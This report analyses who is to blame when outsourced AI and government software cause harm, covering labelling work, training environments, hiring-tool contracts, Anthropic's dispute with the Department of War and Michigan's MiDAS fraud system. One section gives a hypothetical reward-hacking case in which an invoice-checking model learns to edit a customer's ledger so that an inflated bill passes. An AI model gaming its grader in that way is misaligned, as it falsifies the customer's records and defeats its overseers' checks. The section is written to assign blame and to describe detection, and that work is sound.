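The workforce is changing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees doing this work for tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Such workers may be better able to recognise a bad instruction, but that helps only if someone listens to them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation standards, time pressure and inadequate training among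 their problems.

Questions about a harmful label should usually go first to whoever wrote the instructions, which in the freight case was the vendor. The subcontractor's workers may have noticed that people with long careers kept failing to qualify for the "strong" label. The vendor could have learned this from them by letting them flag doubtful instructions and paying them for the time it took.

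### Scoring rules that reward the wrong behaviour

AI companies also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task and a grader scores the result. According to the research group Epoch AI, environments for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, are a major area of growth. Dataconomy mentions that Anthropic reportedly planned to spend more than $1 billion on environments.

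The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, says that preventing it depends on AI developers designing tasks carefully. People interviewed by Epoch AI consistently said that a good environment resists reward hacking, and that quality was hard to maintain while producing more tasks.

Suppose a model provider hires a vendor to build a training environment for checking invoices. The vendor's grader awards full marks whenever the total on an invoice matches the total in the company's ledger. During training, the model learns to edit the ledger. After release, a customer's supplier sends an inflated bill, and the model changes the customer's ledger to match.

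The supplier is at fault because it wrote the grader and could have tried to cheat it before delivery. The provider could also have found the problem by reading trajectories, the step-by-step records of what the model did during training. Wright (2026), in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, warns that a broken environment makes a model worse. Wright works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and drew the advice from years of looking through trajectories. The introduction lists suppliers' failure to read them among the common frustrations of large AI labs. A provider that can detect such faults by reading trajectories cannot easily claim that only the supplier could have known.

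The provider should therefore answer to its customers for the ledger fault, and the supplier should answer to the provider for the bad grader. If the provider had written the scoring rule and the supplier had only coded it, most of the blame would move to the provider, but a supplier that noticed the loophole should still have reported it. A supplier that hid the loophole would deserve more blame, though the provider would still have had the trajectories to check.

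A vendor that builds an accounting product on the finished model cannot see the training tasks and does not know about the grader. But it can give the product inflated invoices and check what happens to the ledger.

### Documents, audits, logs and questions

Documentation would have helped in the freight case if the vendor had listed the ratio of women's to men's pass rates at each cut-off. Cobbe and colleagues are less hopeful about documentation in longer chains. Most documents describe a single dataset or model and leave out how it connects to others, and a company that does not know who will rely on its work cannot be sure which facts to record. Documents also go out of date, as in Sharma and Molamohammadi's case of the purchased matching model.

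Audit rights allow someone to check the result. New York City requires employers to obtain annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but vendors can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required report. The others may have broken the law or decided that it did not cover them, and an outsider often cannot tell which. A separate analysis of 116 filed audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods.

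An annual audit could also have missed the freight company's new cut-off for most of a year. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least every quarter and after any change to the thresholds. Some useful audits do not require access to the model. An auditor can compare pass rates using only the decisions and the applicants' sex, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse that check. The harder obstacle, as in the Workday case, is getting the applicants' data.

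Logs help mainly after something has gone wrong. Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest recording which version of the system made each decision, what settings it used, when the vendor updated it and when a person overruled it. In the hospital example, if the logs showed a speech update on 3 March and missed sepsis cases rose on 4 March, investigators would know to check the update first. To confirm the cause, they would have to run the old version again, which is impossible if the vendor has deleted it. Incident logs are also more useful when companies share them, because one missed case at each of twelve hospitals looks like bad luck until someone combines the reports.

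**Duties to inquire** would make companies ask for information they lack. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could ask customers about their purposes, much as banks do in "know your customer" checks. They point out that this reveals only a step or two of the chain. Inquiries could reach further if each company also had to pass questions on to its own suppliers. The freight company would ask its vendor which cut-offs it had tested, and the vendor would ask the model provider to give notice before changing the model. A small vendor may get no reply from a large provider, but it can tell the client, who can then decide whether to take the risk.

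Sharma and Molamohammadi acknowledge that nobody has validated their recommendations in practice. In a case like the freight company's, a duty to ask before changing a setting, combined with a regular count of who gets rejected, would probably bring the most benefit for the effort, and neither measure requires anyone to understand the whole chain.

### When ignorance is itself a fault

Under Thompson's rule, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind, or deliberately ignorant, if they believe that a fact probably exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The vendor's project manager would be wilfully blind if they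 removed the age comparison from the test plan because they feared what it would show. Removing it only to save two weeks would not be wilful blindness, but could still be negligent.

Negligent ignorance is harder to judge. In her 1983 article "Culpable Ignorance", the philosopher Holly Smith described a well-meaning doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight, having not read the warning against the treatment in a medical journal. Smith asked whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for the earlier failure to read. The vendor's test lead is in a similar position. If only the earlier failure counts, the test lead is equally blameworthy whether or not the client ever raises the cut-off.

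Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that people who act wrongly out of ignorance are to blame only if their ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. If it never occurred to the test lead to try other cut-offs, the test lead may never have knowingly done anything wrong. Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people are also to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to find out and failed to because of a fault such as laziness, overconfidence or lack of curiosity.

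FitzPatrick's standard suits professional work better. The freight company paid its vendor partly to think of tests that the company would not have thought of, so the vendor can hardly defend itself by saying that the test never crossed its mind. Applied to the cases above, the standard gives these results:

| Party | What it did not know | What it could have done | Does ignorance excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
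| Freight company's vendor | How women fared at a cut-off of 75 | Recalculated from its test scores | No |
| Freight company | The same | Asked the vendor, or counted its own rejections | No |
| Labelling worker | What the labels were for | Asked, and perhaps lost the work | Mostly |
| Speech company | That a sepsis product relied on its text | Asked the records platform | Partly, but it should have tested accents anyway |
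| Vendor of the accounting product | That the grader had a loophole | Tested the finished product with false invoices | Yes for the grader, no for skipping the test |
| Bakery with twelve employees | Whether its hiring tool disadvantaged women | Asked the vendor for results from other clients | Yes, if it asked |

Ignorance can also stop being an excuse. The bakery may have had no way to discover a problem when it bought the tool, but it loses that excuse if the vendor writes to say that other clients have found one. Similarly, once a recruiter at the freight company remarks that hardly any women are reaching the interview stage, the head of personnel has a reason to count them. Delaying the count for another month would be a new fault, even if the original mistake was innocent.

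## Whether a contract can move responsibility

One sentence in the freight company's contract could have settled whether the company or its vendor had to test for age effects. A contract can also settle who pays when something goes wrong. Companies sometimes conclude that the client is responsible because it signed, which is often right about who pays but mostly wrong about who is to blame.

### The clauses that divide the risk

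Eight kinds of clause do most of the work. The last column gives invented examples that the freight company might have signed.

| Clause | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines what the vendor must deliver | A score from 0 to 100 for likeness to past quick hires |
| Acceptance test | Sets the checks a system must pass before the client has to accept it | Men and women pass at similar rates |
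| Warranty | Promises that something is true of the product | The system complies with employment law |
| Disclaimer | Rules out promises the client might otherwise rely on | The client is responsible for all hiring decisions |
| Indemnity | Commits one party to cover the other's losses from a claim | The client covers the vendor if an applicant sues it |
| Liability cap | Limits what one party can owe the other | One year's fees |
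| Usage policy | Lists what the client may not do with the product | No rejection without human review |
| Audit right | Lets one party inspect the other's records or tests | The client may see the vendor's test results |

These clauses affect one another. A promise that the system complies with employment law is worth little if the vendor owes at most a year's fees for breaking it. A client that accepts a system may also struggle to complain later about a fault the acceptance test should have caught.

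The freight company would have gained most from a longer acceptance test. If it had withheld payment until the vendor compared pass rates by age at several cut-offs, there would probably have been no claim.

### A $3 million claim and a $200,000 cap

Suppose the freight company pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and 300 rejected applicants win $10,000 each, or $3 million in total. The court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the freight company 30%. Under joint and several liability, the applicants can collect the whole sum from either company, which can then recover the other's share unless their contract provides otherwise.

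| Contract | Whom the applicants sue | Client's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no indemnity | Either | $900,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Vendor's liability to client capped at one year's fees | Client | $2,800,000 | $200,000 |
| The same cap | Vendor | $900,000 | $2,100,000 |
| The same cap, and client indemnifies vendor | Vendor | $3,000,000 | $0 |

When the applicants sue the client, the cap shifts $1.9 million of the loss from the vendor to the client, leaving the client with 93% of a loss for which it was 30% at fault. The cap doesn't protect the vendor if the applicants sue the vendor directly, as Derek Mobley sued Workday, because they never agreed to the cap, so a vendor may also want an indemnity from its client.

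The applicants get their $3 million in every row, but a cap can still cost them most of that money if the client can't pay in full, even though the cap doesn't bind outsiders. Suppose the law lets them sue only the client, and the client has just $1 million. With the $200,000 from the vendor, they receive $4,000 each. Without the cap, the client could have collected $2.1 million from the vendor and paid everyone in full.

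### What providers' terms require of users

Most customers of AI companies never negotiate any of this because they accept standard terms. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The providers generally gave users rights in the code the tools produce and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users ownership of the output and require them to check its accuracy. GitHub's terms require users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

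The providers differed more on who pays for claims. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required users to indemnify them against various claims. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at $100 or a sum based on what the customer had paid, whichever was greater. Under that cap, a freelancer whose generated code leaked a client's records could face a ruinous claim and recover little more than the price of a subscription from Anthropic.

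OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. That condition is fairer than a blanket disclaimer because it makes protection depend on something customers control.

These published terms, some written for consumers, are good evidence of what a small customer gets, but a bank or a government department can often negotiate better ones. As Treude points out, the products rarely remind developers of these duties, so many will see them only once, when they open an account.

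### Whether anyone can show that the check took place

A duty to check the output means more if users can check it and later prove that they did. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares providers' terms with the documentation for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. These agents write a change to a program and submit it for approval, and someone then merges it into the main version.

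Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion. But its documentation describes a product that does this evaluation itself and records an approval if the risk is below a threshold that a person has set. If a change approved this way later fails, the user is responsible for it, although perhaps nobody read the code.

Two of the four tools required some action by a person to merge changes, one allowed an agent to approve low-risk changes, and one only advised a check. Nothing in the documents that Farrag and Saber collected recorded that a user had done the checking the terms required. GitHub's audit log, for instance, showed that someone had submitted a review but not whether that person had approved the change.

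It is hard to prove that a record does not exist. Farrag and Saber asked other readers to test eight of their claims that something was missing. The readers refuted five, and the paper now relies on the claims they did not refute. It also examines documents rather than developers' habits, so many users may be checking carefully without leaving a record. Approvals were weak evidence before AI agents, too. Farrag and Saber cite a study of code review at Microsoft in which only 14% of reviewers' comments were about defects.

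### Formal accountability and practical control

The Cursor case separates having to answer for a decision from being able to control it, though people usually expect the two to go together. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes a similar split when an AI agent assembles a task from several companies' tools. The "interface boundary" is where users start tasks and software routes them, and the "accountability boundary" is where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result and signs it off. A company can hand the interface boundary to an outside agent and still be left with the accountability boundary.

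In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, whether accountability moves with the work depends on how hard the output is to check and how easily responsibility can pass to another organisation. For example, a company can easily buy in text extraction from documents, while a firm of auditors will probably keep the final sign-off. A law firm may use an outside tool to draft documents but remain responsible for what it files. Hydari and Muzaffar use cases like these to illustrate the theory but do not measure how often companies behave this way.

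They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when a company's rules move into informal instructions to an agent. A recruiter might tell an agent to skip people who change jobs often. The instruction has no owner, no version history and no test, and the recruiter's successor may not know it exists. The company is still accountable for every rejection the instruction causes.

At the extreme, nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to understand it. Farrag and Saber call this a "responsibility vacuum", a term they take from Romanchuk and Bondar, who describe reviewers approving changes as a ritual. Suppose an agent produces 3,000 lines of code an hour and a developer can carefully read only 300. The terms make the developer responsible for all 3,000 lines, but blame requires control, and the developer has little control over the 2,700 left unread. Whoever decided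 to run the agent at that speed is more to blame if the unread code does harm.

### The argument for letting companies place the risk

Defenders of free contracting reply that somebody has to bear the risk, and two informed companies usually know better than a court which of them can manage it more cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party best placed to prevent an accident the "cheapest cost avoider". A vendor that faced unlimited claims would charge more or turn small clients away. On this view, a client that would rather pay a low price and buy its own insurance should be free to do so.

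Suppose the $3 million claim has a 2% chance of arising in any year, and an age test costing the vendor $5,000 would reduce the chance to 0.5%. The test would lower the expected loss by $45,000. If the applicants would sue the client, the cap limits the vendor's saving to 1.5% of $200,000, or $3,000, so the vendor has no financial reason to run the test. But the client would save $42,000, so it could write the test into the specification, pay for it and come out $37,000 ahead, in which case the cap would do no harm.

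That answer works only if the client knows to ask, and the freight company did not. The calculation also assumes that people who are harmed make claims. If nine in ten rejected applicants never learn why, both companies can ignore most of the loss, however well they bargain with each other.

Blame depends on what people did and what they knew, not on prices. Suppose the vendor's test lead notices that the system gives lower scores to people with long careers, but keeps quiet because the client has promised to cover any claims. Keeping quiet is just as wrong as it would be without the promise, even though the vendor risks less money.

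A contract can, however, change who would be to blame later by changing who has to do what. If the freight company had agreed to test for age effects and had a competent analyst to do it, the vendor's test lead could reasonably have left the job to the analyst, at least until the test lead had reason to suspect nobody was running the test. Companies can therefore move a duty, and some of the blame for neglecting it, before the work starts, but they cannot move blame for something a person has already done.

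### Contracts between unequal parties

The defenders' argument is harder to apply to the bakery with twelve employees, which cannot inspect the hiring tool, rewrite the terms or estimate the chance of a claim. If every provider makes its users responsible, as those in Treude's study did, switching to a rival won't help. Defenders can point out that standard terms save small customers legal fees. They can also cite OpenAI's protection for business customers as a sign that providers offer better terms when buyers demand them, but the bakery is too small to demand them.

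By the defenders' own principle, the vendor should bear the risk of faults in the model, because it can find and fix them once for all its customers. The bakery should bear the risk of its own settings. Standard terms that put both risks on the bakery do so because the vendor wrote them.

A small vendor can end up liable for losses it didn't cause. A large client may insist on an unlimited indemnity from the vendor, while the model provider caps its own liability at a year's fees. If the provider's mistake then causes a $3 million claim, a vendor with five employees owes nearly all of it. The vendor carries the risk because it had the least bargaining power, although it may be the party least able to prevent the loss or pay for it.

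### Anthropic and the US Department of War

Sometimes a client has more power than its supplier, and the two disagree about how the client may use the product. The largest such dispute is between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Rita Lin, the judge who is also hearing the Workday case.

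American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could neither see how the department used Claude nor shut it down.

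In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

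The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

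The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also held that the company did not fit the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use, and argued instead that it might corrupt a future version.

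A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and fair process arguments. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

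One designation is therefore unlawful and the other stands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

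The dispute has also affected companies that had no part in it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told Lin's court that the first designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work. That restriction is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome nevertheless advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

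### Whether a vendor may restrict a lawful client

The department argues that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company answerable only to its owners should not overrule them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The objection is to a vendor that supplies something the military depends on and keeps control over lawful uses of it.

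Two of the appeals judges raised a different worry at the May hearing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This seems a weak reason to exclude one supplier, because the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

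Anthropic's case rests partly on technical knowledge. Amodei told the department that the company based its limits on its understanding of how the models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A supporting brief, *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects Claude's safeguards as design choices.

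In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors generally, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also says the ruling exposes contractors to punishment for refusing the department's demands.

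The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a vendor can walk away, and Lin wrote that the department is free to choose another. They disagree about whether a vendor may sell with conditions and what a client may do to a vendor beyond taking its business elsewhere.

Conditions agreed in advance are easier to defend than a right to be consulted later. A client that reads a ban on two uses before signing knows what it is buying, but a commander who has to telephone a supplier during an operation cannot know what the answer will be, and people could die because of the delay. Even a fixed ban can be unclear in borderline cases. Officers might disagree, for example, about whether a system that fires automatically at incoming boats counts as autonomous warfare. The department's argument is strongest on these points, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic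 had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

Anthropic's two limits also rest on different kinds of argument. The limit on selecting targets depends on whether the model is reliable enough, which a vendor is well placed to judge. The limit on surveillance depends on whether the law is too permissive. That is a political question on which a vendor has no special authority, though it can still decline to take part in something it thinks wrong.

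A vendor also has reason to want limits because it could be to blame for how its model is used. If it supplies a model for choosing targets while knowing that the model often mistakes civilians for combatants, it knowingly contributes to the resulting deaths, and on Lepora and Goodin's account it may be complicit, even if the contract permits all lawful uses. The department could cite Boyle to argue that a vendor has done its part once it has given a clear warning, but Boyle concerns who pays damages, not who is to blame. A vendor needs to be free to refuse help for which it would be to blame.

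A usage policy does not excuse a vendor that ignores signs of a breach. If the department had secretly broken Anthropic's limits, most of the blame would have fallen on the department, because Anthropic had warned it and could not see what it was doing. But a hiring vendor can usually see what its client is doing. If the freight company's vendor had banned rejections without human review, and could see in its logs that rejections were going out within seconds, it could not keep collecting fees and blame the client for breaking the rule.

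## Whether people harmed by outsourced government systems found someone to answer

Contracts divide the cost of a failure between the organisations that signed them, but people harmed by a government's software have usually signed nothing with the company that built it. Many first learn about the software when money goes missing from their wages. Two long disputes, one in Michigan and one in Britain, provide a fairly full record of whom such people could pursue and what they got.

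### How MiDAS turned a missing reply into fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. A federal judge later called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and had no trained model. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the rules worked.

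MiDAS compared what employers and claimants had reported and sent a questionnaire to any claimant whose record did not match. Failing to reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, counted as fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. Claimants were accused of deliberate deception, but MiDAS had no way of judging intent. It then billed them for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the state began to take the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

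Some of the mismatches arose only because the agency averaged earnings. When it lacked weekly figures, a policy called income spreading allowed it to divide a claimant's earnings evenly across a period. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives her wages of $500 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming.

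Other errors came from files lost in the move from a thirty-year-old mainframe and from scanned documents that MiDAS could not read, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology's reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation. The agency accused Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, of fraud even though he had truthfully reported quitting his job. In April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out the finding and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, but the agency kept issuing automatic findings for another fifteen months.

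### How many findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review in 2016. The state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A separate state audit found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

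The state finished a fuller review in August 2017, covering people who had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports these results:

| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

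That makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. The accusations had affected 49,910 people, including those whose cases had already been settled on appeal. The state began refunding $20.8 million, and according to Michigan Public (2017) it had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

Most of those it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so the 93% is not the share of people who owed nothing. The main wrong was treating mistakes as deliberate and multiplying the amount people were billed.

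The second row suggests that human review would not have been enough. Staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer, and an investigator told to treat silence as fraud is a weak check. The investigators may have received harder cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure exactly how much they helped.

### Who asked for automatic findings

Agency witnesses testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. But a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, helped write the request for bids, which called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG also recommended income spreading and urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too harsh.

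CSG proposed that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, and that the questionnaire say clearly that it concerned fraud. Both measures would have protected claimants, but the agency adopted neither. FAST Enterprises, a software company, then adapted its standard product to the agency's rules. Its contract covered templates for the letters and almost every aspect of the configuration.

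Michigan, the client, had a financial reason not to examine the fraud accusations closely. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to balance the budget. Some of the money came from people who had cheated, but the state would have collected much less under a rule that required evidence of intent.

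### Nine years to a settlement with the state

Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had hidden information and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

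Bauserman also wanted damages, for himself and for others in his position. The courts took years to settle two preliminary questions. The first was whether he had met a six-month deadline. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that he had not, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in 2019, holding that the six months began only when the agency took his property. The second was whether anyone could claim damages from the state when it violated Michigan's constitution. In July 2022 the supreme court ruled four to three that they could, because the benefits legislation offered no adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, which lets courts award damages in some cases, and concluded that this case did not meet it.

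Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that the case had lasted nearly nine years and that about 3,200 people would share the money. That is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost.

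The result was good for those 3,200 people, though slow. But the agency itself attributed about 40,000 false accusations to computer errors, and Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only people who had paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to be heard. People who never paid got no share, even if they had lived under a false finding for two years.

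An earlier federal lawsuit probably did more for most of the accused. In the 2017 agreement that ended it, the state promised to suspend collection under the automated system and review the old findings. The review covered about 40,000 residents, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). People who had appealed individually faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

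Taxpayers funded the settlement. When it became final, the agency's director said that the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system". The system did have limitations, but the agency itself made the rule that treated silence as fraud.

### The claims against contractors and officials

Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered a questionnaire in her online account, and discovered the full amount on her credit report while considering bankruptcy. She admitted she had deleted some of the agency's notifications because she was no longer claiming benefits.

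In 2017 Cahoo and others sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees under a federal statute that allows claims against any "person" who violates constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. The table shows the outcome for the main defendants.

| Defendant | Part in MiDAS | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon Moffett-Massey, agency director from 2014 | Approved forms and changes | Knew of no "issues"; staff had no reason to think automatic findings were prohibited | Immunity |
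| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | Helped to develop or approve forms | Had advised against the logic trees | Immunity |
| CSG | Advised the agency and managed the project | Had no power to set policy and no role in legal compliance | Settled |
| FAST | Built the system | Followed the agency's directions | Settled |
| SAS Institute, a software company | Neither it nor its software contributed to the injuries, the court held | The same | Dismissed |

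The finding about SAS comes from BSP Law's *BSP Wins Dismissal of Putative Class Action* (2020), a notice by the company's own lawyers.

FAST argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person". In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan replied, quoting an earlier appeal in the case, that "MiDAS did not create itself". FAST also argued that it had followed orders, a claim similar to the government-contractor defence from *Boyle*, but Judge David Lawson rejected it. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, so FAST could not claim to have relied on rules that changed later. Lawson added that "just following orders" is no defence for someone with a reason to question the order.

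Lawson held that a jury could also find that both companies had helped to cause the harm, because it was foreseeable that the agency would use the system they had helped to create to make faulty findings. Foreseeability had not been enough to make CoreLogic liable under the Fair Housing Act. Lawson thought FAST had a stronger argument on this point than CSG, because FAST may have had little control over the policies it coded. A consultancy that only gives advice can therefore be easier to hold responsible than the company that writes the software.

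The officials did better in court. Lawson dismissed the claims against three managers who had collected debts or handled related bankruptcies but had not approved the policies behind them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided in June, the Sixth Circuit granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that conduct like theirs was unlawful.

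In 2019 the same appeals court had let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits without warning. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and all of them had stopped receiving benefits before the accusations. The agency sent them notices and began collecting money only months or years later. No earlier case clearly prohibited this procedure, so the officials were immune. The court did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

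Geskey's position is harder to defend morally than legally. He testified that the agency had ignored his objections to the logic trees. But when the US Department of Labor criticised automatic findings in 2015, he drafted the agency's reply that federal rules did not limit them. Losing the internal argument did not oblige him to write the case for the other side, although he might have lost his job for refusing.

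Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, so the thousands of others could get nothing from it. The four plaintiffs settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That is $45,000 each before any fees. Lawyers for CSG and FAST said their clients would have won at trial.

### The proposal to treat vendors as state actors

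The US Constitution mainly restrains governments, so someone whom a company treats unfairly cannot usually bring a constitutional claim against it. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argue that this leaves an accountability gap when agencies buy AI, because governments that face a challenge often disclaim knowledge of the system. Courts already treat some private parties as "state actors", whom the Constitution does bind. Crawford and Schultz discuss three tests:

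- **Public function:** the company does something that is traditionally the government's job.
- **Compulsion:** the government makes the company act as it does.
- **Joint participation:** the company and the government act together.

They propose that developers should count as state actors when their AI systems directly influence government decisions.

*Cahoo* gives the proposal some support. Lawson rejected the contractors' argument that they were not state actors, and private companies cannot claim qualified immunity. Once the last two officials had that immunity, only the contractors remained as defendants. If the contractors had not counted as state actors, the plaintiffs would have had nobody to pursue in that case.

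Precedent is the main legal obstacle. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that nursing homes were not state actors when they decided to move patients, even though the state paid for and regulated the care. In 2019 it reached a similar result for a private company running public-access television channels. Joint participation is plausible for FAST, whose staff worked on the agency's own project teams, but much less plausible for a vendor that sells the same product to a hundred agencies and never meets the people who use it.

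Vendors might also raise prices or demand that the state indemnify them, so that taxpayers pay either way. This is a reasonable worry about compensation, but it matters less for prevention. A vendor that expects to be sued has a reason to object to an unlawful specification before building it, and even an indemnified vendor has to give evidence.

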